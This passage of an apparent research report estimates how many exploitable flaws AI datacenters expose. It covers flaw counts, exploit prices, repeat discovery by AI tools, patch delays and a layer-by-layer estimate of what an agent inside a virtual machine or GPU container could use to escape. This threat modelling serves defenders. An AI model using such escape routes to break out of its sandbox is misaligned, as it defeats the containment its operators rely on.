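second search = p(1 − p)N

Dividing the number of flaws found in the second search by the number found in the first gives 1 − p. If the first search finds 100 flaws and the second finds 60, p is 40%, the code had 250 flaws, and 90 remain. If the second search instead finds 95, p is 5%, the code had 2,000 flaws, and about 1,800 remain.

The same code can therefore seem to have endless flaws to a weak searcher but a limited number to a strong one. The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, searchers find the easy ones first, so the formula tends to underestimate how many are left.

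### What repeated searches found in 2026

None of the 2026 results comes from such a test. The later searches usually used a better model, a larger budget or different code, and developers had not fixed all the bugs that the earlier searches found. The 2026 results still give some indication.

Curl provides the best evidence that the yield can fall. Its developers had used several AI tools on the code before Mythos Preview searched it in the spring, and only one of the model's five reports was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools had. The autumn reports then led to six more low-severity flaws, so some flaws had remained. The tools may have found nearly all the serious flaws they could find, or curl may never have had many.

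Evidence from OpenBSD suggests the opposite. Ozment and Schechter saw reports decline there, yet Mythos Preview produced several dozen findings in the same system. The 27-year-old flaw is in code from 1998, the year their study period began, so it went unnoticed for almost the whole time they were measuring a decline. Reports probably declined because people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time.

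A better model can also find more bugs in the same code. On the 7,000 entry points, two earlier Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275 minor crashes and a single more serious crash. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes and took full control of ten programs. Fuzzers had already tested this code for years.

Anthropic's overall rate of new findings shows no sign of declining. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports 23,019 findings from more than 1,000 projects in May. The total grew by roughly 30 a day over the summer and 200 a day from September to November. But Anthropic was also searching new projects and using newer models, so this growth does not show what happens when a model searches the same code again.

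New search methods may find flaws that earlier methods missed. In October, Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, about 20 per project, according to *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026). Some were protections that had stopped working without anyone noticing, which a search for crashes could easily miss.

Duplicates would be another sign that the supply of flaws is shrinking, since a search that is running out of new flaws should keep finding the same ones. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, 1,654 (23%) are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, although VulnCheck took them as evidence that other people were finding the flaws first. The share could mean that the searches had begun to exhaust some projects, or only that they repeatedly find the most obvious flaws.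 The ledger listed just two duplicates in September, so Anthropic probably marked nearly all of them in one cleanup, and the figures can't show whether repeats are becoming more common.

These results fit Schneier's answer best. A given tool can find most of the flaws it is capable of finding in a small, well-studied program, and a better tool then finds more. Operators benefit only if developers fix the flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The 680 open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports have made 629 fixes, an average of less than one each, which is too few to have removed a large share of their flaws.

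The Linux kernel may give a clearer answer because its developers are fixing flaws fast enough to clear the estimated stock of hidden ones within three years. If the number of fixes per release has not dropped by then, one reason could be that each new generation of models finds flaws the previous one missed.

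## Exploit prices and repeat discovery

Exploit prices and repeat discovery both offer evidence of how many flaws are left, though both are harder to interpret than they seem. A price of $250,000 for a hypervisor escape suggests that such escapes are uncommon. Repeat discovery, in which two people independently find the same flaw, happens more often when there are few flaws to find, so a high rate of it also suggests that few are left.

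### Who buys exploits

Software makers run bounty programs to find and fix flaws. In Google's program for KVM, called kvmCTF, participants reserve time on a guest in Google's lab and try to attack its host (Google, 2024). The reward depends on what the attack achieves. Google pays nothing for known flaws, according to Vumetric's *Google now pays $250,000 for KVM zero-day vulnerabilities* (2024), and Techzine adds that the program excludes flaws in QEMU. Microsoft has a similar program for Hyper-V. It accepts only flaws that nobody has reported to the company, and it offers legal protection to researchers who follow its rules.

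Public contests pay for live demonstrations of exploits. The best known is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, which is part of the security company Trend Micro. The Initiative passes the findings on to the software's makers. Entrants have a limited time to make their exploit work. If the organizers or the software's maker already knew of the flaw, the organizers call the entry a collision and usually pay less.

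Brokers buy exploits to resell them, mainly to governments. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes brokers as paying for exclusive, working capability. The seller must keep the flaw secret from the software's maker, since a fix would end most of the exploit's value. Claudia d'Antoine of the security firm Margin Research explains in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before they pay, and that an exploit may lose its value before it is sold.

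Criminals buy exploits too. The security company BI.ZONE found that 7% of the exploit advertisements it studied on criminal sites from January to October 2026 concerned Linux (Antipov, 2026, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*). Some sales closed within six hours. Nobody independently confirmed that the exploits worked.

### Published prices

An offer shows what a buyer would pay. A payment also shows that somebody had an exploit and would sell it for that amount.

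| Target | Buyer | Date | Amount | Offer or payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVM, full escape | Google | October 2023 | $99,999 | Offer |
| KVM, full escape | Google | June 2024 | $250,000 | Offer |
| KVM, full escape | Google | By July 2026 | $250,000 | Payment |
| Hyper-V | Microsoft | July 2017 and now | $5,000–$250,000 | Offer |
| ESXi | Pwn2Own | May 2025 | $150,000 and $112,500 | Payments |
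| ESXi, with an add-on for attacks across customers | Pwn2Own | May 2026 | $200,000 | Payment |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Pwn2Own | May 2025 | $30,000 | Payment |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Pwn2Own | May 2026 | $50,000 | Payment |
| ESXi or Hyper-V, full escape | Zerodium, a broker | March 2019 | Up to $500,000 | Offer |
| Chrome browser | Crowdfense, a broker | 2024 | Up to $3 million | Offer |
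| iPhone | Crowdfense, a broker | 2024 | $5–7 million | Offer |

Google's payment was for the KVM flaw Januscape. The amount comes from the headline of Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, describes it as the basis of a kvmCTF entry, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026). *Announcing the Windows Bounty Program* (Srinivasan, 2017) gives the 2017 terms for Hyper-V. SecurityWeek (2025) gives the 2025 awards for ESXi, and Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* gives the award for the Toolkit. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports the next year's results.

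Pesoli and colleagues take Crowdfense's prices from a press report and list none for a hypervisor exploit. Zerodium's offer is seven years old, so nobody outside the exploit trade can say what a broker would pay for a hypervisor escape today.

### Does a high price show scarcity?

If exploits for a product were plentiful, sellers would undercut one another and the price would fall, so a price that stays high suggests that few people can supply them. But Pesoli and colleagues treat scarcity as only one of five influences on price. The others are how useful the exploit is to the buyer, exclusivity and other operational demands, legal risk, and cheaper ways to reach the same goal.

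Much of the difference in exploit prices between products comes from how useful the exploits are to buyers. Crowdfense's top price for an iPhone exploit was 28 times Google's reward for a KVM escape, but that ratio doesn't reliably measure their relative rarity. Governments want to read the phones of particular people, and far fewer buyers need to break out of a rented virtual machine. A stolen administrator password can give those buyers the same access, which limits what an escape is worth, however rare it is.

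Most of Google's top reward is for the exploit rather than the flaw. Google offers $20,000 for crashing the host, $50,000 for reading any part of its memory, $100,000 for changing any part of it and $250,000 for a full escape. A finder who had used Januscape only to crash the host would have earned $20,000 for the same flaw. The other $230,000 pays for turning the flaw into a full escape, which takes skill and time even if such flaws are abundant.

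That work includes making the exploit reliable. At Pwn2Own in 2026, one researcher earned $50,000 for an attack on the Container Toolkit, and Childs reports that another team couldn't get its Toolkit exploit to work in the time allowed. One ESXi attempt failed the same way. A broker's customer may need an exploit that works on the first try, on several versions and without being noticed, so most flaws never become exploits of that kind.

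Secrecy and legal risk mainly widen the gap between what brokers and software makers pay. A broker's customer pays for knowledge that nobody else has, whereas Google pays to get the flaw fixed. A researcher who sells to a broker may also face export rules and lacks the kind of legal protection Microsoft offers, so they could reasonably ask for more money.

Many of these prices are each set by a single organization rather than by a market, and the differences in the examples below are unrelated to how many flaws the software contains. Microsoft's range for Hyper-V is the same as in 2017. Vercel's highest reward for an escape from its KVM-based sandbox was $50,000, a fifth of Google's. At Pwn2Own, the award depends on the order of the entries. In 2026, the first successful attack on Windows 11 earned $30,000 and one in the fifth round earned $7,500. A Linux attack that gave a local user more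 rights earned $20,000 on the first day, and another such attack earned $5,000 on the last.

Between June and September 2026, Kim alone disclosed four KVM flaws that, by Kim's account, allow an escape. This is direct evidence that the $250,000 price doesn't mean such flaws are rare. The price is better evidence that few people can do this work. Whoever runs a model that can write exploits is no longer limited by the shortage of people with that skill.

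### Prices since AI made searching cheaper

Published exploit prices mostly haven't fallen, even though AI has lowered the cost of finding flaws. Google raised its top reward for KVM from the $99,999 SecurityWeek reported when it was first announced, but it did so in June 2024, well before the AI results of 2026. The website anintent splits the 2026 award for ESXi into a $150,000 base and a $50,000 add-on. By that breakdown, the base is the same as in 2025. The award for the Container Toolkit rose by two-thirds.

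Because the organizers fix these prizes in advance, extra supply affects the contest in other ways. In 2026 Pwn2Own ran out of time slots. SecurityWeek cites a report that several teams could not register, and that some researchers then took their findings to the makers or published them. The contest paid for 47 new flaws, up from 28 the year before, but total prize money rose by only 20%, so the average per flaw fell from about $38,500 to $27,600. Some of that drop comes from a different mix of targets, so it is weak evidence that prices fell for comparable flaws.

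Pesoli and colleagues report that Google's bounty programs paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, and that Google has since adjusted its rewards for Android and Chrome. The curl project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. Stenberg's October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, described the flood of invented AI reports that came before the decision. Good reports later arrived in large numbers even without a reward.

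The best sign that exploit costs are falling comes from outside datacenter software. In October 2026, the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to combine three flaws into a working attack on Chrome in six days. The headline of The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) puts the attack's value at $250,000. If a seller can build an exploit in a week that buyers price as if it took months, either the price will fall or many more people will start selling.

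D'Antoine expects the effect to vary by product. She proposes calling an exploit a "half-day" if the software's maker doesn't know about it but AI models search that software heavily. Such an exploit may stop working at any time, and the buyer's rivals may already have it. Pesoli and colleagues also expect prices to diverge, with raw reports becoming cheap and reliable exploits staying expensive. Neither work has the 2026 broker prices that would settle this.

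### Two estimates from 2017

The value of a secret exploit depends on how soon somebody else finds the flaw, and Rescorla argues that the value of a fix does too.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had built and kept. They estimated that an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, and that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites this rate as background to coordinated disclosure, which assumes that a reported flaw is unlikely to be found again before its fix is ready.

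Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and calculated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the gap between the two studies would grow with time. Within five years, outsiders would find 25% of the flaws RAND studied at RAND's rate, and 56% to 67% at the rates in *Taking Stock*.

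Much of the gap comes from where each team looked:

| | RAND | *Taking Stock* |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | A private collection with working exploits | Flaws that people had reported to the developers |
| What counts as a repeat | The flaw later becomes public | A second person reports it |
| Repeats it misses | Finders who also kept the flaw secret | Finders who never reported it, or who came after the fix |
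| Likely effect of the selection | Too low, because skilled people choose flaws that others overlook | Too high for hidden flaws, because reported ones are easier to find |

Both methods miss people who find a flaw and don't disclose it, so both understate the true rate of repeat discovery for the flaws they cover. RAND's figure is useful to a government deciding whether to keep an exploit. The *Taking Stock* figure is more useful to a maintainer judging whether someone else will find a newly reported flaw before the fix is out.

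### AI tools and the same flaws

Maintainers reported far more repeat discoveries in 2026. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained in May of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools." According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. Clemens Lang, a Red Hat engineer, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the flaws were still secret.

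Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

None of these accounts gives a rate, because none includes the number of flaws that had only one finder. Pwn2Own results allow a rough count. On the first and last days of the 2026 contest, six of the 24 successful entries (25%) used at least one flaw that was already known. Five of the six targeted AI coding agents or software for serving models, and the other targeted Linux. Hypervisor flaws can also be found more than once. In 2025, one of the two flaws in the second ESXi entry had also appeared in an earlier entry (Paganini, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*).

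Tests that compare AI models seem to show the opposite. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects with the same instructions. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they found 121 distinct potential issues. All three models found one of these, exactly two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the other 100. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) describes a similar result for commercial AI tools.

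Echo's counts imply that when one model found an issue, any given other model had about a 16% chance of finding it too. That is close to the rate in *Taking Stock*, though Echo's figure covers a single search and the *Taking Stock* figure covers a year. If each model had found the same number of issues, the overlap would suggest roughly 300 such issues in the three projects, of which the models together found 121. The projects were application libraries, so the estimate is weak evidence about hypervisors.

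A single search also doesn't reliably show what a model can find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview. With three attempts per bug, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts and found three of the six bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once and Kimi K2 never did. *HoF-Bench* (2026) used 95 CVEs that the startup AISLE credits to its AI systems and gave each model the files that contained the flaw. The models could find most of the flaws again, but not in any single run. Repeating the search helped, especially when the runs were divided among different models.

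The number of people searching largely resolves the conflict between Echo's test and the maintainers' complaints. Suppose each search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. Two searches will rarely both find it, but if 20 other people each run one, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does, and with 100 people the chance is over 99%. Many more people are now searching. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and groups credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders.

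RAND's 5.7% is therefore probably far too low for the Linux kernel, KVM and other open code that many people search with AI. It may still be reasonable for Nvidia's closed libraries or server management firmware, which few people search. In popular code, more frequent repeat discovery makes a fix more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker already had or would soon have found. It also makes waiting for a fix riskier, because keeping the report private no longer keeps the flaw secret for long.

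## The time from a released fix to an installed one

A released fix protects only the machines it is installed on, and for most datacenter software the operator decides when to install it. The largest public studies of this delay cover ordinary companies and the flaws those companies have the most reason to fix quickly, which are the ones in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

### Repair times at 13,000 organizations

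The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches that also tracks how organizations fix KEV flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports the results for more than 13,000 organizations in the year to October 2025:

| | Previous study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a KEV flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of KEV flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
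| Median number of KEV flaws an organization had to fix | 11 | 16 |

The median of 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that these organizations finished fixing. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, so they can't have fixed half of them within 43 days.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for bugs. The surge therefore does not explain the slowdown, and the figures for 2026 could be worse.

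### Qualys's survival curve

An average of completed repairs leaves out the slowest ones, which may never finish. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) avoids this problem with a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still unfixed after a given time. Qualys, a security company that supplied data for Verizon's study, tracked 527 million instances (each one flaw on one machine) in the year to October 2025.

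| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open, year to October 2024 | Still open, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The curve drops quickly at first and then flattens into a long tail. In the later year, it fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364, when about 47 million instances were still open. Qualys suggests several reasons, including systems too important to interrupt, unclear ownership and limited maintenance windows. The true tail may be somewhat larger, because Qualys couldn't follow flaws for the full 364 days if they were listed late in the year.

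Qualys's data imply that companies had fixed 91% of instances after a year. Verizon's figure is lower, at 26%, because it counts a flaw only once an organization has fully fixed it. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of having the fix, an organization with 14 vulnerable machines would have fixed them all about 27% of the time. Verizon's measure is more relevant to an agent that can run jobs on many machines, since one unpatched machine may be enough for it to exploit the flaw.

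The area under a survival curve is the average time an instance stays open. Joining Qualys's data points with straight lines gives an average of about 70 days, counting only the first year, whereas the median for instances that were eventually fixed was 13 days. For a machine with 12 relevant flaws a year, Little's law gives an average of 2.3 open flaws using the 70-day average and 0.4 using the 13-day median. More than half of the 70 days come from the period after day 91, when only a fifth of the instances were still open.

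The delay may be even longer than 70 days, because that figure is counted from the day CISA lists a flaw rather than the day the fix comes out. CISA listed the flaw in AMI's MegaRAC server management firmware 106 days after AMI published the fix.

Qualys argues that companies had more to fix and did not slow down. The number of instances rose by 78% in a year, and companies closed 68% more of them, which supports this view. Qualys also cites the median time from detection to repair, which stayed at nine days. That is weaker evidence, because the median excludes instances that are still open and could stay flat even if the hardest repairs had stalled. Qualys sells the kind of automation it recommends.

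In each of the four years that Qualys studied, companies fixed only about 40% of vulnerability instances within a week of detecting them. According to Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers see this rate as a possible "speed of light", or upper limit, for processes that depend on human approval and maintenance windows. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes the Verizon report's lead author, Alex Pinto, as saying that patching faster is "impossible" at current volumes. CISA's 2026 directive BOD 26-04 nonetheless recommends fixing some of the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to Garrity.

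### Attacks that begin before the fix

The time to exploit is the time from the release of a fix to the first known attack. It is negative if the attack came before the release. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and minus one day in 2024, according to Qualys. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of minus seven days for 2025, based on work by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant.

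A few very early attacks can make the mean time from fix to first attack negative, even when most flaws are first attacked after the fix. If attackers first used nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days. Qualys dated the first known attacks on 52 prominent flaws and found that attackers had used half of them before disclosure, including a Windows flaw they had used 182 days before it became public.

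Patching still helps after the first attack, because other attackers often follow. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before patches came out and three more exploited afterwards.

In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE was published. The share was 23% in the first half of 2026. Garrity notes that some of the flaws exploited this early were not zero-days. A fix can come out before its CVE, as several gVisor fixes did.

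The median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. For half of the exploited flaws, operators therefore had at least 80 days between publication and the first known attack.

All these samples include only flaws that attackers used, so they overstate the risk from an average flaw. The 29% is about 256 flaws, or 0.5% of the 48,172 CVEs that Qualys counts for 2025. The targets in these samples are also unusual. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) bases its metrics on the company's investigations of targeted attacks, and Kutscher links the negative mean to spies who attack network devices. Website software accounted for a third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws in the first half of 2026.

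The measured speed can also depend on which flaws are sampled. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of five days until CISA lists a flaw as exploited, compared with VulnCheck's 80. Rapid7 appears to concentrate on newly disclosed, severe flaws, while VulnCheck also includes old flaws that attackers have only just begun to use. Rapid7's mean was 28.5 days, almost six times its median, so a few slow cases raise the mean considerably here too.

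These figures describe the actions of human attackers, few of whom start inside a virtual machine or a GPU container. A lack of known attacks on a hypervisor or GPU driver is therefore weak evidence about what an agent already inside a virtual machine or container could do.

### Ordinary companies and cloud operators

Qualys's curve mixes laptops with servers, which companies patch at very different speeds. Among the 52 flaws, the median repair time for laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days. Infrastructure often took months:

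| Product | Median repair time for one flaw |
|---|---|
| Veeam backup software | 116 days |
| Oracle WebLogic, which runs business applications | 125 days |
| F5 network equipment | 231 days |
| Cisco IOS XE, which runs network equipment | 232 days |

Qualys attributes the delay to maintenance windows, limits on downtime and manual updates. AI servers have similar constraints, so these products are a better comparison than laptops.

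Virtualization software is also often left unpatched. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) compares the share of affected machines missing fixes for KEV flaws across product types. Virtualization and hypervisor flaws had the second-highest share, after development tools. In nearly every category, more than half of the machines lacked the fix.

Some cloud operators patch much faster. OVHcloud finished patching its hosts against the KVM flaw Januscape on the eleventh day, and DigitalOcean had patched its fleet against CVE-2026-99312 within 17 days of the fix entering the main kernel code. After similar periods in Qualys's data, about half or more of the instances were still unpatched.

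Large clouds have several advantages. Their hosts are similar, so one test covers many machines, and they can afford staff who specialize in updates. They may also learn of a flaw early, as DigitalOcean did.

Two examples don't establish a typical speed, particularly since an operator that took four months would have little reason to publish the dates. Technology companies can also be slow to update, as when version pinning kept serious fixes out of two microVM products. But the two cases do show that the slow first week in Qualys's data comes from how most companies work rather than from a technical limit.

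### Clusters that run long GPU jobs

No public study appears to measure how long GPU clusters take to install fixes. Verizon's and Qualys's published figures don't separate GPU clusters from other systems, so the delay has to be estimated from how these clusters work.

To update a GPU machine, an operator first drains it, which means the orchestrator stops sending it new jobs and the operator waits for the running jobs to end or stops them. The operator then installs the update, restarts the machine if necessary, tests it and returns it to service. Cloud operators can often skip the wait by moving a running virtual machine to another host. Moving a virtual machine with a whole GPU is much harder, because part of the job's data is on the card.

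How hard it is to take a machine out of service for an update depends on what the machine is running. On a host that runs short scripts in sandboxes, the current scripts may all finish within minutes or hours. An operator that serves a model to many users normally runs several copies, so it can update a few machines at a time while the others handle requests.

Large training runs are harder to interrupt, because their machines work in step and stopping one can stop them all. Updating 500 machines in groups of ten could interrupt a run 50 times unless the operator had spare machines to swap in. If the operator waited for the run to end, a fix released at a random point in a six-week run would go uninstalled for three weeks on average.

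Stopping the whole run once may lose less time. Training programs regularly save their progress and can resume from the last save. If a run saves every hour and an update takes two hours, each update would delay the run by 2.5 hours on average, including half an hour of lost work. Monthly updates would then take up 0.3% of the available time, and weekly updates 1.5%. If one update in ten also caused a day of troubleshooting, these percentages would roughly double.

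These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that lost computing time alone does not justify delays of many months. Operators may worry more that an update will slow the run or change its results, which is also a reason to stay on one tested driver branch. Hardware failures interrupt large runs anyway, and operators could install available fixes during some of those stops.

The nearest evidence therefore gives a wide range of patch times for AI datacenters. Two cloud companies updated their hosts' kernels in about two weeks, while ordinary companies took a median of four to eight months to fix the infrastructure products in the table. A large cloud operator's sandbox hosts are probably near the fast end. GPU machines running long jobs may take much longer to patch, and firmware fixes take longer still because server makers must first release their own versions.

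### Updates that cause outages

Operators also have a good reason to wait, because an update can break a working system. For example, Ubuntu released fixes for three escapes in the container software runc on November 4, 2025, and corrected faults in that update 20 days later. An operator who waited for the corrected version avoided those faults but remained exposed to the three published escapes for those 20 days.

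Several prominent outages in the United States in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. They affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped departing flights nationwide. Officials specifically attributed only the NSA's outage to patching.

An internal NSA system for sharing classified information went down on November 17. The NSA said the problems arose during "scheduled routine maintenance" (ABC News, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the outage to maintenance of PHP, software that runs many websites (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026). The system appeared to be working again by November 20 (DiMolfetta, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications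 network appears fixed, people familiar say*, 2026).

Clayton also argued more broadly that institutions are patching and upgrading more often, and that systems can fail when they are taken down and restarted. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the outages had different causes, and ABC News reports that officials blamed old technology for the halt to flights. The November outages are therefore evidence that patching can disrupt an important system, but not that it caused a nationwide series of failures.

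Senator Mark Warner said that AI is finding flaws across so many systems that organizations have to fix them all at once, which strains systems not built for that pace. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials also see a greater risk of downtime if organizations rush fixes. The government planned to ask companies to tell customers about upgrades in advance so that customers could prepare.

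If an operator holds every fix for an extra 14 days, Little's law implies that a machine with 12 relevant flaws a year will have an average of 0.46 more flaws open at any time. At 24 flaws a year, the same wait adds 0.92. A delay that seemed reasonable before AI models sped up discovery now leaves more flaws open, even though each update is just as likely to fail as before. Operators may underestimate the security risk of waiting because a failed update is obvious immediately, while an open flaw causes no trouble until someone exploits it.

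## An estimate of the exploitable surface

The exploitable surface is the set of flaws, known and undiscovered, that code in a given position could reach and use. Nobody appears to have measured it for an AI datacenter. The figures for the separate layers allow a rough estimate, but several inputs are guesses, so all the results below are illustrative.

### The layers compared

| Layer | Serious flaws recorded a year | Age when found | Delay before machines have the fix | Access needed | Evidence |
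|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | 60–400 | Median 0.7 years for all bugs, 5.4 for CVEs in long-term branches | About two weeks at two clouds, often months elsewhere | Any program that shares the kernel | Good on counts and ages, weak on severity |
| KVM and host networking | 7 in 2026 | 1–18 years, mean 7.4 | As for the kernel | Control of a guest, mostly with nested virtualization on | Good dates, few cases |
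| MicroVM engine | 0–1 per engine | Unknown | From none to at least 90 days in products | Control of a guest | Thin, with little public testing |
| Nvidia's GPU driver and vGPU software | At least 77 in 2026 | Unknown | No survey | Use of the card | Nvidia decides what to count |
| runc and Nvidia's Container Toolkit | About 4 | About 10 years for two runc flaws | No survey | Choice of a container's image or settings | Detailed, few cases |
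| Kubernetes and add-ons | About 11, of any severity | Unknown | No survey, but many clusters run unsupported versions | An account in the cluster | Good counts, little else |
| BMC firmware | About 2 in AMI's | Unknown | 37–141 days for three server makers to release a fix, plus installation | Administrator rights on the host, or the management network | Poor, with few people searching |

The kernel's range is 1.9% to 13% of the 3,069 flaws that developers fixed in 2024, based on two of the shares in Alsawaf's sorting. The seven flaws in the next row are the six serious KVM flaws published in 2026 and PwnEscape, which is in the host's networking code. Nvidia's 77 flaws are those rated high or critical in its September bulletin, and some may affect only Windows.

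Many of the flaws that researchers can date in these layers are years old. After a flaw is announced, most of the delay in patching comes from the companies that pass the fix on and the operators that install it. Exploiting most of the flaws requires access that an agent may have from the start, such as an ordinary account or control of a guest virtual machine.

The layers differ most in how many people search them for flaws. Ranking them by recorded flaws would put BMC firmware near the bottom, which is probably too low.

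### Known flaws that are still open

By Little's law, the average number of known flaws open in each layer of a machine's software is the yearly rate of new known flaws multiplied by the mean time to install a fix. Adding up the layers gives the average for the machine. The next table uses one rate per layer and three installation times: roughly 14 days, which two cloud companies achieved; about 70 days, the average for ordinary companies in Qualys's data; and about 180 days, the average for an operator that updates once a year.

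| Layer | Serious flaws a year | Open at 14 days | Open at 70 days | Open at 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | 170 | 6.5 | 33 | 84 |
| GPU driver | 8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| runc and the Container Toolkit | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| **Total for a container with a GPU** | 182 | 7 | 35 | 90 |
| KVM and host networking | 7 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| MicroVM engine | 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Total for a microVM without a GPU** | 8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

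The kernel's rate is 5.6% of the 3,069 fixes, the share that still looked serious after Alsawaf's models had analyzed the surrounding code. For the GPU driver, four of the 15 flaws in Nvidia's May 2026 bulletin could give a Linux user more privileges. Applying that share to the roughly 30 flaws a year in 2023 and 2024 gives about eight a year. The estimate excludes Kubernetes and firmware because code in a sandbox normally has neither a cluster account nor administrator rights on the host. The exploitable surface is larger for an agent that has such access.

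The kernel makes up more than nine-tenths of the total for a container, so an error in its rate changes that total more than the same percentage error in all the other rows combined.

These totals leave out flaws that developers have fixed without recognizing them as security problems. Such a fix may never reach an older Linux distribution, whose maintainers copy over mainly the changes they know to be important. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes several cases of this on a machine with all of its distribution's updates installed, and argues that operators should assume slow-moving distributions are vulnerable.

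### Latent flaws and the surge in discovery

The same formula gives the number of latent flaws if the time is the mean lifetime of a flaw. Three of the KVM escapes published in 2026 (Januscape, CVE-2026-99312 and ITScape) were about 16, 4 and 2 years old, a mean of 7.3 years. If developers introduce one such flaw a year, about 7 are latent at any time, and if they introduce five a year, about 37 are.

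The rate is harder to choose than the age. Using all seven flaws from 2026 gives 7 × 7.4, or about 52 latent flaws. However, this assumes a steady state, in which people find flaws as fast as developers introduce them, and 2026 was far from steady. Suppose that developers introduced one flaw a year and seven were latent when the year began. If better tools then uncovered six, two would be left at the end of the year, but the formula would give 6 × 7.4, or about 44.

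A recent search of the Linux kernel shows how large this error can be. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports that an automated system found 948 flaws that let a local user gain administrator rights. The search and analysis took ten days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million*, which is a rate of about 34,600 flaws a year. Multiplying that rate by Qu's mean lifetime of 2.1 years would give about 73,000 latent flaws of this kind alone, compared with the earlier estimates of 6,400 and 15,600 for all kernel flaws.

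A surge also makes the average number of known flaws misleading. Spread over a year, 948 flaws that each stayed open for 70 days would add about 180 to the average. But at the end of OpenAI's ten days, only 61 of the flaws had a fix in the kernel, which left 887 open at once. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion.

The formula can also err in the other direction, because mean lifetimes leave out flaws that are still hidden.

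Counting backward avoids both problems. All seven flaws in KVM and host networking appear to have been in the code on January 1, 2026, so at least seven were latent that day. This count requires no assumption about rates, but it is a minimum that will grow whenever someone finds another flaw that was present on that date.

### A check on the kernel estimate

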